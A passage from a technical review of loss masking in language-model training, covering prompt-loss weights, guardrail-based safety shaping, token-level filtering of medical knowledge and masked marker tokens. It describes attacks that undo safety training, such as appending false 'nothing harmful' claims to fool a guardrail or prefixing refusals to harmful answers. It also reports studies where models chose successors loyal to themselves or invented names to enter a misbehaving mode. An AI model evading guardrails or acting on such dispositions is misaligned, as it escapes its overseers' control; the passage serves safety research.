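Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 on two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets, and tested each of the 60 fine-tuned models on 13 benchmarks. The weight made no clear difference on the two datasets where replies were longer than prompts. On the third, where prompts were about twelve times as long as replies, a moderate weight did best overall, with an estimated optimum of 0.24. The gain was about 20 percentage points on benchmarks that require long answers, and under 2 points on multiple-choice questions and most short answers.

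That third dataset is unusual because Huerta-Enochian and Ko made it by reversing ordinary examples. Each prompt is a long answer, and the model has to infer the request behind it. A loss on these prompts is therefore largely a loss on well-written answers, which may be why long answers kept improving as the weight rose to 1.

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared training with full weight on the user's text to training with none. Across seven datasets, full weight raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average on 18 standard language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points. In conversation, the benefit varied more. On one dataset with long prompts and short replies, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 4.4 to 9.8 percent, while on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, it stayed at 33 percent.

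Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model trained with the prompt loss had a slightly higher loss on the training replies than the model trained without it (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on replies from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). The benefit was largest with few training examples and with prompts much longer than replies.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest test, with 525 fine-tuned models covering five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of the two weights. The conventional loss never had the best average score, and the best combination beat it by 6.55 percent on average. That figure overstates the gain, because they picked the best of 35 combinations on the same benchmarks they report. They also found that a higher prompt weight tended to work better on datasets with relatively long replies, the opposite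 of the two earlier findings. A correlation across three datasets is very weak evidence, however.

They also reversed the mask, training on the prompts and masking the replies. With Tülu-v2, the resulting models still beat the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Here, training on the prompts made the models better at replying, even though the replies were excluded from the loss.

### Unsafe passages in otherwise safe replies

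A mask can also cover only part of a reply. When a company lets customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, the model may lose its safety training. The reply in a customer's example may start with a refusal, then give harmful instructions and end with another refusal. Deleting the whole example wastes the safe parts, and keeping it unmasked trains the model on the harmful ones.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, propose "dynamic safety shaping". A guardrail model, which is a classifier that judges whether text is safe, reads the reply up to the end of each five-token segment and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The score divides each token's loss between two terms:

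$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[s_t\,\ell_t + (1 - s_t)\,\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The model trains normally on safe text, where $s$ is close to 1. On unsafe text, the ordinary loss nearly vanishes and a KL penalty pulls the model's predictions towards those of the original chat model.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one test, all the customer's examples were harmful. In the other, 5 percent were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. They measured safety as the share of replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that GPT-4o judged safe. The original model scored 90.2 percent.

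| Training | Safety, all data harmful | Safety, 5% harmful | Mathematics problems solved, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.3% | 4.2% | 33.0% |
| Deleting flagged examples | 79.2% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Dynamic safety shaping | 89.4% | 95.0% | 36.4% |

Setting $\lambda$ to zero would remove the KL penalty and leave a soft loss mask. Peng and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Safety on AdvBench stayed between 94 and 95 percent for the first three and fell to 82 percent at 2. They did not try zero, so their results don't show how much safety would remain with the soft mask alone.

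Masking both the prompt and the whole reply has the same effect as deleting the example, because the example then contributes no gradient. The guardrail missed 3 percent of the harmful examples, and training on those alone was enough to lower safety from 90 to 79 percent. Masking whole replies would have allowed the same drop. With a KL penalty, the model also trains on the other 97 percent of the examples, which pull it back towards its original behaviour.

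Results with a worse guardrail, which missed 18 percent of harmful replies, fit this account. Safety fell to 56 percent with deletion but was 90 percent with dynamic safety shaping. However, dynamic safety shaping also scores each reply in segments, so it can catch harmful segments in a reply that passes as a whole. Peng and colleagues showed how much this could matter by ending every harmful reply with a sentence claiming that it contained nothing harmful. The first guardrail then missed 34 percent of the replies, and safety fell to 15 percent with deletion, compared with 85 percent with dynamic safety shaping. The false claim comes too late to change the scores of earlier segments. A mask based on those scores would have the same advantage, so only a direct comparison between such a mask and dynamic safety shaping could show what the KL penalty adds.

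### No signal, an anchor and a push

The difference between masking and a KL penalty is easiest to see in the gradients. The gradient of the KL penalty on a token's logit is

$$p(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

Suppose that the original model begins a harmful answer with "Sure" 2 percent of the time and otherwise begins with "Sorry". Training on other examples may then move the probability of "Sure" in either direction. At a position where "Sure" is the unwanted token, the three methods have these effects on its logit, with each penalty at full weight:

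| Current probability of "Sure" | Masking | KL penalty | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | down, 0.40 | down, 0.20 |
| 2% | none | none | down, 0.02 |
| 0.5% | none | up, 0.007 | down, 0.005 |

Masking and the KL penalty have the same effect only when the probability equals its starting value. The penalty always pulls the probability back towards that value, so its usefulness depends on the reference model. If the original model began with "Sure" 20 percent of the time, the penalty would help preserve that rate. The penalty therefore suits a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, but not a pretrained model that has never learned to refuse. This pull can't fully explain the results of Peng and colleagues, because it would not by itself make a model safer than the original. After training on only harmful data with their method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies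 86 percent of the time, up from 74 percent before. The segments that the guardrail scored as safe may have contributed, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

The penalty also preserves the model's predictions only where a developer applies it. Deep Token, an earlier method, concentrates a similar penalty on the first five tokens of the reply. When Peng and colleagues put a longer, safe-sounding refusal before each harmful answer in the training data, the Deep Token model's safety fell to 1 percent, while that of their own model stayed at 92 percent.

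Applying a strong KL penalty everywhere can keep a model from learning to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues added one to ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA, hoping to reduce overfitting. The model kept almost all of the base model's ability on standard language tasks, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2.58 to 0.06 percent, close to the base model's 0.01. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) confines the penalty to tokens related to safety but keeps the ordinary loss on every token of the answer, so the two terms oppose each other on a harmful token. Dynamic safety shaping instead reduces the weight of the ordinary loss as it increases the weight of the penalty.

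## Medical knowledge in models trained from scratch

Chat models can write user messages despite the mask because they learned to write them in pretraining. Rathi and Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine by masking from the first step of pretraining, so any medical knowledge in the finished models must have come from the masked run itself, not from earlier training. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

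Medicine stands in for knowledge that a developer might want to withhold, such as how to make a biological weapon, because models this small have hardly any dangerous abilities to remove but can learn some medicine. The models were supposed to keep their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic that targeted dangerous knowledge directly. Deleting documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, measured relative to random guessing.

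Rathi and Radford trained some models with medical tokens masked and others with replacement, which swaps each medical token for the same placeholder token and masks the loss on the placeholder too. In the sentence "Doctors treat botulism with an antitoxin, so call an ambulance", a model trained with masking has "botulism" and "antitoxin" in its context when it predicts "call", while a model trained with replacement has two placeholders. Replacement therefore removes medical words both as context and as targets. Rathi and Radford expected a trade-off, because masking keeps the surrounding text coherent but might let the model learn what the medical words mean.

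### Finding the medical tokens

According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, about 77 percent of the web pages contained at least one medical word. Deleting whole documents is wasteful because medical words are mixed in with other text. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of pages, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical.

To label individual tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features in a 9-billion-parameter Google model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

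Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is an illness or a computer. It still disagreed with the autoencoder on 11 percent of tokens. The definition of medicine left out psychology, wellness, public health and pregnancy, so the models trained on those subjects as usual.

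### Loss on medical text

Rathi and Radford first measured each model's loss on medical papers. To put the result on a meaningful scale, they asked how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. If the loss of ordinary models falls with training compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$, and the loss of filtered models falls as $bC^{-\beta}$, then setting the two equal gives the slowdown:

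$$\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_{\text{filtered}}^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

On medical text, $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$, so the slowdown grew with scale. A larger ordinary model learns more from the medical text it trains on, while a larger filtered model can improve at medicine only by generalizing from other subjects and from medical text the classifier missed.

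At 1.8 billion parameters, replacement gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for deleting documents. Rathi and Radford plot the slowdown for masking but don't give a figure. They report that token-level filtering beat document filtering at every size, so the slowdown for masking is above 30-fold. It is probably smaller than for replacement, since restoring the lost performance by fine-tuning on medical papers took about a quarter as many tokens after masking as after replacement.

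Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the exact slowdown of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models they trained.

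Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3 to 50 percent in models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token-level filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering, so the gains did not come simply from removing more text.

They also tested starting the masking late, using models with up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40 percent of the way through training made masking about ten times less effective on the compute scale, because by then the model has learned some medicine, which the mask doesn't remove. This suggests that a developer who masks only during fine-tuning should expect a much smaller effect than masking from the start.

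### Why loss alone is not enough

Rathi and Radford warn that raw loss is a somewhat "privileged" measure for masking, because the mask acts on it directly. A masked model could predict the words of medical papers poorly and still have learned medicine from reading them as context, in which case the loss would make masking look more successful than it was.

In another experiment, they applied RMU, a method for making a trained model forget a subject by pushing its internal representations of that subject towards a random direction. Before fine-tuning, the resulting model had about three times the medical loss of the model trained with replacement. That loss fell steeply after a couple of steps of fine-tuning on medical papers, so the network had evidently kept much of its medical knowledge despite the high initial loss.

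Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models questions to answer. Smaller models were too weak for the results to be meaningful, even when trained on unfiltered data.

### Choosing an answer

In the multiple-choice tests, the model reads a question with four possible answers and writes one letter. It never has to produce the medical words, so it could score well if masked training had taught it to understand medicine but not to write about it.

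Rathi and Radford first fine-tuned the models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions from general datasets to teach them the format. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, all the filtered models, including the masked ones, scored around chance. They scored about as well as the ordinary model on subjects outside biology and medicine, and those trained with token-level methods scored slightly lower than it in biology.

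Reading medical words without predicting them therefore taught a model of this size little that it could use in an exam. However, the exam scores don't show whether masking worked as well as replacement. Even the model trained with document filtering, whose slowdown was only about 30, was near chance on both exams, so a stronger method could not have lowered the scores much further.

### Answering in its own words

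For free answers, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models as chat assistants and asked them common health questions that people type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Token-level filtering made them about three or four times less relevant and coherent than the ordinary model's. Their correctness fell by a factor of 10 according to the paper's main text, and of up to 20 according to the caption of its chart. Neither figure separates masking from replacement, but the paper prints sample answers for each:

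| Question | After masking | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| How do adults usually get botulism? | Through bullying, peer pressure and social media | It is a new or larger cell, often the result of cell division |
| How do a cold and Covid differ? | Both involve temperatures below 0°C, but Covid is a virus | Both are a lack of heat |
| Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected? | Diabetes can, with a healthy diet and exercise | Yes, but therapy should not try to "fix" the problem |
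| How do doctors treat an arterial thrombus? | It is an infection of the heart and liver, treated with medications | By monitoring and relieving blood pressure |

The ordinary model answered the first question by naming the bacterium and saying that people catch botulism from contaminated food.

The wrong answers suggest that where no loss applied, the models predicted the closest material they had been trained on. Bullying, therapy and healthy eating belong to psychology and wellness, which the classifier was told not to flag. Cell division is biology, and cold weather comes up in many kinds of text.

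The masked model may have picked up a little from context. Its answers linked "diabetic retinopathy" to diabetes and described Covid as a virus. But when asked whether lung cancer can be cured, it answered that the most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer, while the model trained with replacement at least answered yes. The paper prints only five questions, chosen at random, and neither model does clearly better on them.

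### Copying a medical word without knowing what it means

The filtered models repeated "botulism", "Covid" and "lung cancer" fluently but got almost everything about them wrong. Rathi and Radford saw this pattern throughout the replies.

Copying generalizes because a model can learn it from text on any subject. A web page about a castle or a football club repeats the same unusual name many times, which trains the model to give higher probability to words that have already appeared. The model then does the same with "botulism", even if it was never trained to predict that word. The tokenizer probably helps, since it splits rare words into fragments that also occur in ordinary words.

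The cause of botulism is different because text about castles doesn't state it, and the sentences that do state it have the key words masked. A similar difference appeared with the fictitious authors, where a model could copy a name from a question far more easily than it could recall one from a birthplace.

Counting medical words in a model's output would therefore exaggerate what the model knows. A filtered model may also be able to copy the right answer from a medical textbook page that a user pastes in. Rathi and Radford note that document filtering has failed against attackers who supply the missing information in the prompt, and they recommend using other safeguards alongside it.

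### Recognising questions it should refuse

A developer may want a model both to know nothing about a dangerous subject and to refuse questions about it. Wang and colleagues found that masked training improved recognition of toxic comments. In a similar test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer all others.

The model trained with replacement refused new health questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, while the masked model refused them slightly less often than the ordinary model. Neither started refusing harmless requests. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Reading medical words as context therefore gave the masked model no advantage here. The replacement model learned the rule best, although it had never seen most of those words.

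Rathi and Radford think that refusing medicine is easier than recognising toxicity, because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas a toxic comment can consist entirely of words that are harmless elsewhere. A further test with small models supports this. Linear probes could separate medical from other text about as well in filtered models as in ordinary ones, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models.

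### Tokens that the classifier misses

In the worked calculation, insults that the classifier missed did the most damage where every other next word was masked. This situation is common in medical text. Nearly every sensible next word after "the bacterium that causes botulism is" is medical, and so would be masked. If the classifier misses the answer in a few documents, those missed answers may be the only targets the model gets after that phrase.

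Rathi and Radford measured the effect of classifier errors by flipping some of its labels at random. Flipping 10 percent raised the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. In models with up to 521 million parameters, the first extra errors did the most harm, and later ones did progressively less. The slowdown fell along a power law, so even a small increase in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective.

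These random flips don't quite imitate a poor classifier. They unmask some medical tokens and mask some harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missed medical tokens. They also expose a little of every medical topic. A real classifier probably tends to miss the same kinds of words, which could leave one topic almost entirely unmasked and another almost entirely masked. The average loss might be similar in both cases, but the difference would matter to a developer worried about one particular topic.

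Setting a poor classifier to flag more tokens can make up for its misses, but it also flags some harmless text. When Rathi and Radford tried this with masking, it worked better on larger models because they could learn the other subjects from the remaining text. As the models grew, strict masking came closer to the goal of high loss on medicine and low loss elsewhere, but it still raised the loss on other subjects at every size. A developer who wants the extra safety therefore has to accept a weaker model or a larger training run.

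When Rathi and Radford trained the classifier with one label per sentence or per document instead of more precise labels, the resulting filters were only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. Token classifiers trained on a weak model's labels also became more accurate than that model, but document classifiers did not.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better on larger models, but they worry that this trend could eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is very small by current standards, so the experiments can't show whether this would happen.

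### Adding a push against medicine

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether active suppression adds anything to filtering. They argue that filtering gives a model "no explicit signal" about the unwanted subject, so its behaviour on that subject depends on the remaining text. The same is true of masking.

They used the same kind of models and the same medical task. They first deleted the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5 percent. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise the loss, which lowers the probability of the medical text. For comparison, they trained other models with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder, but none with masking alone.

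The table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to medical questions, compared with ordinary training:

| Parameters | Documents deleted | Tokens replaced | Documents deleted, with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.39 | 2.39 | 3.94 |
| 224M | 1.24 | 2.47 | 4.19 |
| 521M | 1.37 | 2.61 | 4.79 |
| 1,030M | 1.27 | 3.04 | 4.09 |

Replacement achieved between half and three quarters of the increase without using ascent. The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because Glarou and Jaggi weakened the ascent and replaced more tokens in the largest models. Both methods changed the loss on general text only slightly.

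Some of the extra increase may not reflect missing knowledge, since gradient ascent can push the probability of a correct answer below what a model without the knowledge would assign. But gradient ascent did more than lower those probabilities, because the largest suppressed model needed about nine times as many tokens of medical papers as the model trained with replacement before it predicted such papers as well as an ordinary model.

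Suppression also depends on accurate labels. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a medical document the classifier misses stays in ordinary training, and suppression can counteract it only by generalizing from other documents. The model also trains against any harmless text the classifier wrongly selects, as with the penalty on toxic sentences. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality to measure these effects.

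### Knowledge and disposition

A model that has learned no medicine can't answer medical questions, but a model that has read nothing about AI still behaves in some way when a prompt calls it an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and had them choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in that role, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on unfiltered text chose to misbehave 45 percent of the time. Removing text about AI, including stories of evil machines, lowered the rate to 31 percent. Leaving that text in and adding about 1 percent of synthetic text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. On questions for which the researchers had written no synthetic text, the corresponding rates were 40, 22 and 6 percent. The experiment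 filtered whole documents and did not use a loss mask, so it is only indirect evidence about masking. The filter also removed discussion of AI in general, including good examples along with bad ones. Still, masking stories about misbehaving AI would also give the model no examples of good behavior, and for a disposition, providing good examples seems to matter more than removing bad ones.

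## Special marker tokens that are never a prediction target

Almost every word in the experiments so far was a prediction target in at least some places. "Scum" is still a target when a gardener writes it, and the medical terms that Rathi and Radford masked were still targets wherever the classifier missed them. If a developer masks a token at every occurrence, its probability should fall almost everywhere, even without a penalty.

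A marker token can be left out of the loss by accident. Training programs pad short texts with a filler token so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and they mask the loss on the filler. If the end-of-text token is used as the filler, the mask can also cover the real endings, and the model gets no training in when to stop. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids this by using a different filler and keeping the loss on the end-of-text token.

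### Why the logit falls

For each token, a transformer stores an output embedding, a list of numbers that it multiplies with the hidden state to get the token's logit. Let $e_s$ be the output embedding of a marker $s$, and $h_i$ the top-layer hidden state from which the model predicts token $i$. The gradient of the masked loss on $e_s$ is

$$\nabla_{e_s}\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i m_i\,\big(p_i(s) - [x_i = s]\big)\,h_i$$

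where $[x_i = s]$ is 1 if the next token is the marker and 0 otherwise. That term is the only one that can raise the marker's logit at the position being trained. Since $m_i = 0$ wherever the next token is the marker, the term vanishes from the sum. What remains is the softmax push from every unmasked position, in proportion to the marker's current probability there. One small step of size $\eta$ on this embedding changes the marker's logit at any position $o$ by

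$$\Delta z_o(s) = -\eta \sum_i m_i\,p_i(s)\,(h_i \cdot h_o)$$

The logit falls wherever $h_o$ points in roughly the same direction as the hidden states in the sum. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, argue that the output embeddings of tokens that are never the right answer all move away from the model's average output vector. These embeddings come to share a direction, which lets the model give all of these tokens very negative logits.

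If so, the downward push on the marker's logit also reaches fully masked contexts, such as a phrase that the marker always follows. The change in the probability of "scum" after "You are pond" was undetermined because other documents could raise or lower it. No document directly raises the marker's probability. But training also changes the hidden states, and a change that makes a similar token more likely could also raise the marker's logit. The marker's probability is therefore very likely, but not certain, to fall.

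### Models that share input and output embeddings

A model also needs an input embedding for each token, the list of numbers it starts from when it reads that token. Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use the same list for reading a token and for predicting it, while others, including Llama and OLMo, use separate lists.

In a model with shared embeddings, the marker's embedding gets a second gradient from every later word that the model predicts with the marker in its context. This gradient can point in any direction. When the marker always precedes sentences about viruses, for example, training might move its embedding closer to those of "virus" and "infection" if that helps the model predict what follows. The marker would then become somewhat more likely wherever those words are likely. The softmax push grows with the marker's probability, so it would counteract a large rise,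 but the final probability depends on both gradients and need not approach zero.

With separate embeddings, the second gradient applies to the input embedding and not to $e_s$. The marker then has one embedding for its role as context and another for its role as target, but both roles share the rest of the network's parameters.

### Tokens that models almost never write

Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appear in its training data. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in GPT-2's vocabulary. Later models that reused the vocabulary with different training data could hardly produce it.

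Candidate tokens were tested with prompts that repeat a token many times. A model should continue the repetition for almost any ordinary token, so a token counted as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 percent. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed the test, and 175 of those were among the 993 that looked most suspicious from their embeddings alone. The embedding measures also tracked how often each token occurred in the training data, over ten orders of magnitude.

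This supports the account of the output embeddings, but the repetition test is weaker evidence about masking. A token absent from training also has an untrained input embedding, so the model may fail to repeat it because it can't recognise it. A masked marker's input embedding does get trained, because the marker appears in context throughout training.

The closest match to a masked marker is the start-of-text token in Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model from AI21. The embeddings show that the token was clearly present in training, yet its highest probability in the repetition test was about 1 in 100 million. Another model might not give its start token such a low probability, because Jamba's predictions are unusually sharp in general. Land and Bartolo think this sharpness may come from its architecture.

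Land and Bartolo also found that supposedly unused tokens, such as the one that stands for a hidden word, often seemed to have had some training. This is probably because code and guides about language models contain them as plain text, which the tokenizer converts into the real tokens. A developer who wants to mask every occurrence has to find these too. When Land and Bartolo prompted one of Mistral's commercial models to repeat under-trained strings, it occasionally output control tokens, including a numbered one with no obvious use. This suggests that a token with a very low probability in ordinary text may be more likely after strange prompts.

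### Marking hazardous text

Two methods from 2026 build on inoculation prompting, which *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced. In inoculation prompting, a prompt explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it later without that prompt. The newer methods replace the prompt with a new token, a marker that is masked from the loss.

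Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call their version Token Inoculation. They continued pretraining chat models on biology papers, with a marker before each sentence that scored as hazardous (about 40 percent of sentences). They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, with the marker just before each correct or supposedly correct answer. For 500 of these questions, they added a second copy that had no marker and a refusal as the answer. In both stages they masked the loss on only the marker, so the models were still trained on all the hazardous text after it.

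The mixed-context calculation shows why the mask was needed. At the start of a reply to a hazardous question, the next token in the data is the marker 2,000 times and a refusal 500 times. Without the mask, the marker's limiting probability would be 80 percent, and a model that picks the most likely token would write the marker and then answer the question. With the mask, only the refusals contribute to the loss, and the marker's limiting probability is zero. Blocking the marker during generation would also leave the refusal as the most likely reply.

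The figures for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show how much depends on that one token:

| Where the marker appears | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10.1% | 86.3% |
| At the start of the reply | 80.4% | 0% |
| In the user's message | 8.2% | 88.8% |

Lee and colleagues did not train a model with the marker unmasked, so they did not measure what the mask adds. They cite earlier work by Slocum and colleagues, who used synthetic documents to teach a model invented facts. Masking a tag in those documents kept the model from bringing up the facts in unrelated conversations.

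How the marker's embedding is initialised also matters. Lee and colleagues set it to the mean of existing embeddings, using other special tokens in Qwen and eight words such as "virus" and "toxin" in Llama. If the output embedding starts this way, the marker's logit is the mean of those tokens' logits, and its probability is their probabilities' geometric mean, which is tiny unless all of them are likely at once. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers gave their chat markers random embeddings and left them unchanged through pretraining. When training on the markers began, the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilised the larger of their two models. They solved this by setting each marker's embedding to the mean of the embeddings of the word fragments that spell it, then running a short warm-up.

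### A comparison of masked and unmasked markers

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, give the only direct comparison. They trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The synthetic documents show AI systems behaving badly in a special mode, named by a new "quarantine" token, and state that the systems behave well outside it. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, each with a system prompt that placed the model in the mode. They then tested the model without the token.

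With the marker masked, the model gave harmful advice on 21 percent of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49 percent for a model with the same prompts but no synthetic documents. On six tests of broader misbehaviour, the two models averaged 17 and 41 percent, respectively.

They then repeated the procedure without the mask, keeping everything else unchanged. The two models were equally safe before the training on dangerous advice, but afterward the masked model was "markedly safer" when the prompt left out the marker. It also kept slightly more general ability. Both models transferred harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as replying in German, equally well. O'Brien and colleagues show the size of the safety gap only in a chart and write that the reason masking helps "remains poorly understood".

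The two runs differed only while training on the synthetic documents. The general chat data never contains the marker, and the dangerous-advice data contains it only in the system prompt. The loss there covers only the replies, so the marker had no loss in either model. Yet the difference in safety appeared only after the later fine-tuning.

The derivation above suggests an explanation. Without a mask, the synthetic documents train the model to expect the marker in text about AI assistants. A plain prompt like "You are an AI assistant." might then make the marker likely enough that the model writes it and enters the mode. But O'Brien and colleagues blocked the marker during generation in their reinforcement-learning experiments, and if they also did so here, the model could not have written it. Even then, the expectation might have an effect through the hidden states. Fine-tuning could make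 the dangerous advice depend partly on expecting the marker, so that a plain prompt would bring out some of that advice too. A model trained with the mask never learns to expect the marker, so the advice would depend more on reading it.

In this experiment the mask probably worked mainly by preventing a rise in the marker's probability, because the softmax gradient had little time to lower it. The run on the synthetic documents took 573 steps with a peak learning rate of one millionth. The optimiser moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so each number in the marker's output embedding could have moved by about 0.0003. If there are 4,000 such numbers and the hidden state's values are around 1, the logit could have fallen by about 1, which would cut the marker's probability to roughly a third. Without the mask, each occurrence of a rare marker pushes its logit up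 by almost the maximum amount and also sends a strong gradient through the rest of the network.

Several experiments could test this explanation:

- Measure the marker's probability in both models after plain prompts, before and after the dangerous-advice training. If the two are equally low, the explanation fails.
- Test the unmasked model with the marker blocked and with it allowed. A large difference would mean that the model enters the mode by writing the marker.
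- Train a third model with an unlikelihood loss on the marker. If a low probability is what helps, this model should be at least as safe as the masked one.

Each version would also need several runs. O'Brien and colleagues compared one run of the masked model with one run of the unmasked model. When they retrained the masked model on a fresh sample of documents, its two misbehaviour rates were 26 and 19 percent instead of 21 and 17.

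A model that is unlikely to write the marker can still enter the mode without it. When the system prompt said "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, the rate of harmful advice rose from 21 to 51 percent. During reinforcement learning, models that could not write the marker invented other names for it, and one offered dangerous first aid for a seizure "in **elcome mode**". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) found more generally that models can describe in ordinary language the meaning they have learned for a new token (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). Those ordinary words are prediction targets throughout the training data, so masking the marker doesn't lower their probability.

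### Why ordinary harmful text is different

Most harmful text consists entirely of ordinary words, and for an ordinary word the term $[x_i = s]$ is still in the gradient at every unmasked occurrence. If "pond" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus and a developer masks it in 20 insults, the other 9,980 occurrences still push its probability up. Masking can therefore change the word's probability only in particular contexts, as in the earlier cases.

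In technical subjects too, the words of a masked sentence can be prediction targets elsewhere. Lee and colleagues stress that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary and concepts. In one of their documents, the marker precedes a sentence about how immune cells control the Epstein–Barr virus. The next sentence has no marker, but it also uses "control", "cell" and the name of the virus. If the first sentence were masked, the model would still be trained to predict nearly all its words in other text.

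A marker can become ordinary text if the tokenizer doesn't recognise it. Without an entry for Lee and colleagues' marker, the tokenizer splits it into five common fragments, each of which is a prediction target in other documents.

### Slurs and other distinctive words

A slur is somewhere in between. If it is a single token, has no innocent meaning and occurs only in abuse, a good classifier could mask nearly every occurrence, and the softmax would lower its probability much as it lowers a marker's.

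The few occurrences that escape the mask limit how far a word's probability can fall. After long training, a word's average predicted probability roughly matches its frequency among the unmasked targets. Suppose a slur makes up one token in 100,000 and the classifier masks 99 percent of its occurrences. Its average probability would then settle near one in 10 million, a hundredth of what it would be without masking. The classifier may be right to leave some occurrences unmasked, because news reports, court records and dictionaries quote slurs without being abusive, and some slurs are also everyday words for animals or food.

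The effect is less uniform for a slur that the tokenizer splits into fragments. The first fragment may also begin dozens of harmless words, in which case it generally keeps its probability. Later fragments may appear in a fully masked context, but unlike a marker, their probability is raised by training on other words that contain them.

A pretrained model has a further disadvantage because its earlier training has already raised the slur's logit in abusive contexts, and a short masked run like O'Brien and colleagues' would barely lower it. Land and Bartolo's repetition prompts could measure the effect in the models that Wang and colleagues trained on Reddit. If this account is right, the slurs with the highest share of masked occurrences should have lost the most probability, and insults made of everyday words hardly any.

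## Corrupted words and wrong reasoning steps

A researcher who inserts errors into a text knows where they all are and can mask them without a classifier. In two such experiments, masking the errors helped very little. In one, most of the harm came from having the errors in the context, where they remain even when their loss is masked. In the other, the models rarely repeated the errors even without a mask.

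### Plausible wrong words and random ones

Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10 percent of the words in web text before training on it. In some runs the replacements were random tokens from the whole vocabulary. In others they were plausible words. To choose these, Yuan and colleagues used a small language model to rank the possible next words given the preceding text, then picked one ranked between 10th and 50th. Higher-ranked words were often the original or a close variant.

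In the sentence "She made a pot of coffee and ground more beans", a random replacement for "coffee" might be "parliament", while a plausible one might be "soup". The plausible replacement depends only on the words before it, so it may not suit the words after it. A GPT-2 model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original words, 6.6 on plausible replacements and 17.4 on random ones.

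Using their separate context and target copies, Yuan and colleagues put the same wrong words into either copy or both. They later added a mask and a flag:

| Training | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "coffee" | "coffee" |
| Errors in targets only | "coffee" | "soup" |
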